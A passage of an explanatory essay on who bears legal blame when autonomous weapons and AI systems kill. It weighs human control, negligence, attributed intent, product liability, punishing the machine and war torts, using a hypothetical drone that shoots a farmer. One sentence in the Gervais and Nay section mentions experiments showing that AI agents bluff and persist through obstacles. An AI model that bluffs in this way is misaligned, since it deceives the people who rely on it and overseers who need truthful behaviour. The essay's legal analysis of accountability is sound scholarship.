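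In "Guilty Artificial Minds" (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer had 513 participants read about a person, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants blamed all three to a fairly similar degree and were about equally willing to say that each had known of the risk. They mostly declined to say that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense when given that option. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when harm resulted than when it did not, perhaps because they did not want to excuse the humans.

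In a related experiment by the same two researchers, 347 participants read about an AI system that risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more participants blamed it and the less they blamed its user. If the same is true of weapons, an army that describes its drones as intelligent may protect its commanders from blame, even if it doesn't mean to. But these participants were rating short stories and had nothing at stake. Neither experiment was about war or measured whether people thought the machine had killed on purpose.

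Later work supports the finding that people apply similar standards to humans and machines but blame them differently. In 2025, Malle and colleagues reported 13 studies of trolley problems with more than 7,000 participants. People blamed humans less than robots for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several, and otherwise blamed them about equally. In the missile story, though, the human attracted extra blame for holding back. Whether the human or the machine gets more blame therefore seems to depend on the situation, so we can't assume that a jury would be consistently harsher or kinder to a machine.

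### Meaningful human control

Instead of looking for someone to blame after a death, governments could require armies to keep enough control over their weapons that someone will always be answerable. Campaigners call this meaningful human control. The phrase became popular before anyone had defined it precisely, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in 2018. It has two conditions:

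- *Tracking*: the whole system, including the people and the machines, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

They adapted these conditions from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of responsibility, which Matthias also uses. Neither condition requires anyone to operate the weapon directly. A person who approves strikes every few seconds, based on a coloured box on a screen, may have less meaningful control than someone who carefully prepared a weapon that then acts alone.

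The drone that shot the farmer fails the tracking condition because nothing in its software could respond to the most important reason not to shoot him, which was that he was a farmer. An investigator could test for this in a simulator by changing the morally relevant facts and checking whether the drone behaves differently, much as Ward and colleagues tested for intent by guaranteeing an outcome.

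Tracing may also fail, because the developer understood the classifier but not the valley, and the commander, who knew the valley, may never have heard that the classifier confused pipes with rifles. But the condition can be met by someone who was only "in a position to" understand, and a commander with a manual that was frank about the classifier's errors was in that position.

These two conditions mostly replace intent rather than restore it. A commander could satisfy both without intending, or even foreseeing, the death of a particular civilian, because a system that responds well to reasons can still make mistakes. He would have a general intention to kill enemy soldiers in a certain area, and a weapon that reliably carried out that intention and no other. The tracing condition is closer to knowledge than to purpose. It makes sure that somebody knew enough to be blamed for recklessness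 if the decision to launch was bad, but it does not turn recklessness into intent.

### What governments want

A US Department of Defense directive, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, instead calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that people can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon. The commander who sent the drone into the valley made all of those decisions, so he could argue that he complied. The directive also requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care, so the likely fault is again carelessness rather than intent.

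The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would leave less to the commander. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, and requirements for human supervision. Under these rules the farmer's drone would be illegal however carefully anyone used it. In November 2026 the ICRC (2026) told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

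Governments have been discussing these ideas in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding what kind of agreement it would be. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using this work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts' draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon by what it does, without mentioning whether it intends anything, so governments can regulate such weapons without settling that question.

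The Convention's review conference in November 2026 had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding agreement or open to negotiating one. But the Convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

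*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. At about 2 a.m. it still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer a commitment to make the instrument binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and governments will decide only after that whether to make it legally binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

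Whether the rules are binding could affect who is to blame for a death like the farmer's. If a binding treaty banned drones that hunt people, launching one would be wrong in itself, however sensibly the commander had weighed the risk. If there were only voluntary guidelines, a commander who ignored them might still look careless, but he could say that his government had never agreed to be bound.

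## Holding people liable without proving a machine's intent

Courts hold people liable for many deaths that nobody intended. A haulage company is liable when its driver carelessly kills a pedestrian, and a manufacturer may be liable for a faulty brake even if it took all reasonable care. Several legal scholars propose treating AI in much the same way, so that judges need not decide whether a machine really had an intention. Their proposals work best in civilian life, where there is usually a company to sue. Suppose a private security firm guards a warehouse with the kind of drone that killed the farmer, and the drone kills a passer-by carrying a length of pipe.

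### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape liability by replacing its employees with software. To prevent this, they propose two approaches that the law already uses for people and companies. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and apply an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done.

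In both cases the people and companies behind the program pay for the harm. They may be liable for what it does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to others when it foreseeably causes harm. Nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used a program instead of a person. The passer-by's family could therefore win by showing that the developer should have tested the classifier on pipes, or that the firm should not have armed a drone next to a public road. They would not have to prove anything about the drone's state of mind.

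Ayres and Balkin argue that the law requires proof of a person's mental state mainly to protect people's freedom. In *Counterman v Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the speaker had some understanding that his statements were threatening, partly because people might otherwise stay silent for fear of being punished for an innocent remark. Software has no freedom to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

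That is true of the software, but a person still bears the consequences. This matters little when that person only has to pay damages, as in defamation and copyright, the two areas Ayres and Balkin work through, but it matters much more in a murder trial. A court would bring back something close to the rule in *DPP v Smith* if it presumed that the drone intended a foreseeable death and then attributed that intention to its operator.

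A standard of reasonable care also leaves some families without compensation, because neither the developer nor the firm was negligent if both behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin allow for strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, but they would mostly limit it to areas where the law already imposes it on people.

### Intent for one purpose at a time

Gervais and Nay think courts can go further and treat some of a machine's conduct as intentional. They say the machine is not a legal person, but they treat that as separate from whether a particular legal rule should count its conduct as intentional and, if so, which human or company should answer for it. A third question is how to manage the risk, for example through compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. In a claim for damages, a court could find that the drone's conduct was intentional without implying that anyone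 was guilty of murder.

They list five factors that favour treating conduct as intentional:

- the system starts things or chooses its methods without a human controlling it at the time;
- it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
- its design leads people to rely on it;
- nobody can fully explain or reconstruct its behaviour;
- its owners use it where mistakes are especially dangerous.

The warehouse drone meets all of these except perhaps the third. But the fourth is a strange sign of intent, since we are usually less confident that someone meant to do something when we can't explain why they did it. It makes more sense as a rule about evidence. A firm that chose to use a system it can't explain should not benefit from that, and Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw conclusions against it. If the drone destroyed its own log in the explosion, a court could draw conclusions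 against the firm without calling the killing intentional.

The label might even hurt the family, because many liability insurance policies exclude harm that the policyholder intended. An insurer could try to cite the attributed intention to avoid paying.

In criminal law, Gervais and Nay are more cautious and use the machine's behaviour as evidence of what people knew. Once experiments have shown that AI agents bluff and persist through obstacles, a company that deploys one somewhere dangerous will find it harder to claim it was unaware of the risk. If the company deliberately avoids readily available tests, a court may treat it as knowing what it avoided learning.

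They also suggest new endangerment offences. The Model Penal Code already makes it a crime to recklessly put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. A similar offence for deploying badly controlled AI would apply equally to the two commanders with identical, badly tested drones, but they would be convicted for launching the drones, not for the death.

### *Quoine v B2C2*

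A court in Singapore had to decide whose state of mind counts when two programs trade with no human watching. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to buy and sell cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine. The program normally took its prices from other traders' orders. Its programmer, Mr Boonen, had included a fallback price in case those orders ran out. The fallback was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate at the time of the dispute.

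On 19 April 2017 the orders ran out because Quoine had failed to update several of its systems. Quoine's software then began automatically closing some customers' positions and bought ether for them at B2C2's fallback price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, because a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input and does only what its programmer set it up to do. *Explainable machine learning*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, quotes the trial judge's remark that such programs "have no mind of their own".

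The judges considered what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. If he had learned of the mistake in that time and left the program running to exploit it, that would have counted against B2C2. It would have been enough for him to foresee that the other side would be acting under a mistake of this general kind, even if he did not foresee the exact fault. The judges accepted that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and protect his firm, not to exploit anyone's error. They also held that the mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contracts. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades.

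The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. That was easy to answer, because when Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and that the law should not bind people to trades caused by an obvious malfunction.

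The trial judge left open what should happen if a computer used artificial intelligence and could be said to have a mind of its own. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* takes up this question by asking whose mental state would matter if a non-deterministic AI made the contract.

The warehouse drone may be as deterministic as B2C2's program, though, because a neural network that has stopped learning can also give the same output every time it receives the same input. Determinism may therefore be the wrong thing to look for. The important difference is that Boonen had typed in the price and could explain why, whereas nobody typed in an instruction to attack people carrying pipes. The drone's developers chose an objective, training data and tests, and training produced the behaviour.

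A court could still use part of the majority's approach and ask whether the developers knew, at any time between training and the attack, that the classifier confused pipes with rifles, and whether they let people keep using it. Mance's approach would be easier to apply, since anyone watching the video might have seen at once that the man was harmless. But in the trading case, his approach would only have cancelled some trades and returned the money, and it is much harder to justify sending someone to prison because of what an imaginary observer would have noticed.

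### Reading human fault from a machine's design

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang's *Operational Agency* gives courts a way to look for this kind of evidence. It treats a system's objective as evidence of its makers' purpose, its predictions as evidence of what the makers could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took.

For safeguards, they use a formula from an American judge, Learned Hand. A person is negligent if:

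`B < P × L`

B is the burden of taking a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose retraining the classifier with pictures of tools would have cost $2 million (B) and removed a 60 per cent chance of one wrongful death, which a court values at $5 million. P × L is then $3 million, which is more than B, so the developer should have retrained it.

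The same evidence can help divide liability. Mukherjee and Chang would place most of the liability on the user if a malicious instruction defeats strong safeguards, and on the developer if weak safeguards fail after an innocent instruction. They warn that if responsibility isn't traced this way, blame may fall on whichever human was nearest. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

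They also apply the doctrine of innocent agency, which is much like the Rome Statute's rule on committing a crime through another person, but with a machine as the innocent party. The doctrine would work well against the malicious developer whose drone attacks people in religious dress, but it would not help in the case of the passer-by, because an innocent agent must be carrying out someone's guilty plan.

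This approach might lead developers to build systems that predict less, because a drone that estimates casualties creates evidence against its makers that one producing only a recognition score would not. *Operational Agency* partly addresses this by treating a harm as unforeseeable only if the developer would have missed it even after reasonable inquiry. Mukherjee and Chang accept that some behaviour may be impossible to trace to any particular design choice, and their method leaves causation to be proved separately.

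### Punishing the machine

In "Punishing Artificial Intelligence" (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider whether a court should convict the AI itself when it does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human is guilty. A conviction might deter developers and owners, who would not want to lose a valuable system, and it might assure victims that the law condemns what happened to them.

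Abbott and Sarch think an AI could meet the law's requirement of a guilty state of mind without having a human mind. The law could attribute that state of mind to the AI, as it does to a company. Or it could use a functional test based on Bratman's account of intention, such as whether the system steers its behaviour towards a result and adjusts when circumstances change.

They nevertheless advise against treating an AI as a criminal, because doing so could encourage claims that it has rights and draw attention away from the people behind it. Much of the benefit is also available by other means. They would prefer wider civil liability, a designated person with legal duties for a system, and new offences covering careless design, testing and operation.

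Gervais and Nay add that nobody can deter or shame an AI system, and that it can reappear in another form. The warehouse drone might already have destroyed itself, leaving only other copies of its software to punish. A court order to delete every copy would be hard to distinguish from a product recall.

Making the AI a legal person would not solve this problem either. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that nonhuman legal persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. Those people can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced, but an AI agent may have no such person behind it.

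### "The AI did it"

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text of *Civil Code section 1714.46* on Public.Law. The bill that created this rule, AB 316, passed its final Assembly vote by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

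Under the law, the claimant still has to prove a case, and the defendant may still use evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The drone's developer could not say "the drone chose to shoot him", but could say "we could not have foreseen that it would shoot someone carrying a pipe", so much of the old argument could return as a dispute about foreseeability.

Even so, the ban removes a story that may influence judges and juries too much. *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* draws on research into how people explain events. It argues that lawyers can easily manipulate descriptions of AI as autonomous to reach the conclusion they want.

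The European Union has gone further for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. If a manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. Judges can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

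Under the directive, courts assessing a defect must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a manufacturer can remain liable for faults introduced by updates under its control. But the manufacturer generally has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test for a defect would also be awkward to apply to a weapon, because a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and a weapon is supposed to be dangerous.

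A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Suing an army

The farmer's family might never get to argue any of this in court. Courts in one country generally cannot hear claims against another country over what its armed forces did in war. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts had to respect Germany's immunity even in claims about atrocities by German forces in the Second World War. Suing in the courts of the army's own country can be just as difficult. American law, for example, bars claims against the government that arise from combatant activities in wartime.

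Contractors may be protected too. *Boyle v United Technologies* (1988) concerned a US Marine pilot who drowned when he could not escape his helicopter after it crashed into the sea. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. A developer that knew its classifier confused pipes with rifles might therefore be protected if it told the army, but not if it hid the problem.

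Both kinds of protection blocked lawsuits by families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with the highly automated Aegis combat system, mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Humans decided to fire. Families sued the United States and companies that had made the ship's weapon systems, and a federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

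The farmer's own government could make a claim under the law of state responsibility. A state is responsible when its forces break a rule of international law, and this does not require proof of intent unless the rule itself does. Additional Protocol I also makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. That covers the soldiers who launched the drone, though not the drone itself. The claim could succeed if the soldiers failed to take the precautions the law requires, even if none of them committed a war crime.

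Such claims are slow, and the money normally goes to the government. The Democratic Republic of the Congo brought a case in 1999 over Uganda's conduct in a war. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay Congo $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people. If the army that killed the farmer took every required precaution, it broke no rule and owes nothing.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed filling this gap with what she calls war torts. Most war crimes require someone to have acted wilfully. In "War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons" (2016), she argues that these weapons may do things that would be serious violations of the laws of war without anyone having acted that way. She argues that states should be liable for such acts, much as people who carry out dangerous activities are liable for accidents. In "War Torts" (2022),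 she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. The farmer's family would then need to prove little more than that the army had killed him.

This would give an army a financial reason to reduce its drones' error rate, because it would pay for each mistake. But a rich state might accept the cost, and an army could deny that the drone was its own. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and they haven't yet agreed even on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

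The approaches compare as follows for a death like the farmer's or the passer-by's:

| Approach | What someone must prove | Who pays or faces punishment | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody took less than reasonable care | The careless person or company | Payment for deaths that happen despite reasonable care |
| Strict product liability | A defect caused the death | Usually the manufacturer | Any finding about whether people behaved badly |
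| Attributed intent | The machine's conduct meets the chosen factors | The company behind it | The difference between a person who meant to kill and one who did not |
| Design as evidence | The system's aims, predictions or safeguards reveal human fault | Developers, deployers and users, according to their fault | Cases that nobody can trace to a human choice |
| Endangerment offence | Somebody knowingly took an unjustified risk | That person | A conviction for the death itself |
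| Punishing the machine | Its behaviour meets a functional test of guilt | In practice, its owner | A defendant who can deserve or understand punishment |
| State responsibility | A state's forces broke international law | The state | Payment for lawful attacks, and usually the family's own right to claim |
| War torts, in the 2022 version | A state's military action harmed a civilian | The state | A clear line between lawful and unlawful killing |

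### Payment without condemnation

A family that receives money may still feel that nobody has admitted doing wrong. The settlement for Flight 655 provided $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. These amounts may be a reasonable estimate of lost income, but they don't account for the wrong of killing a child. A state that pays under a scheme like Crootof's could also call the payment a routine cost of war, whether its commander had made an honest mistake or had sent the drone to a market on purpose.

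The objection is strongest when somebody did intend the death. If the commander chose the market because he wanted to kill civilians, compensating their families should not spare him a trial. A compensation scheme would have to leave prosecutors free to act, and would ideally give them any evidence it uncovered.

When nobody intended the death, a finding of intent would be false, however satisfying. The law can still condemn what happened in ways that are weaker than a murder conviction but accurate. A court that finds negligence tells the family that someone failed in a duty to the person who died, and a state that breaks international law may have to acknowledge the breach or apologise as well as pay compensation.

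The objection is a bigger problem for strict liability and compensation funds, because they allow a family to be paid without anyone finding out whether someone did wrong. Answering it would require a separate inquiry with access to the drone's log, the test results and the orders. The farmer's family could then learn whether he died because of a fault nobody had noticed, or because someone had read a report about pipes and rifles and launched the drone anyway.
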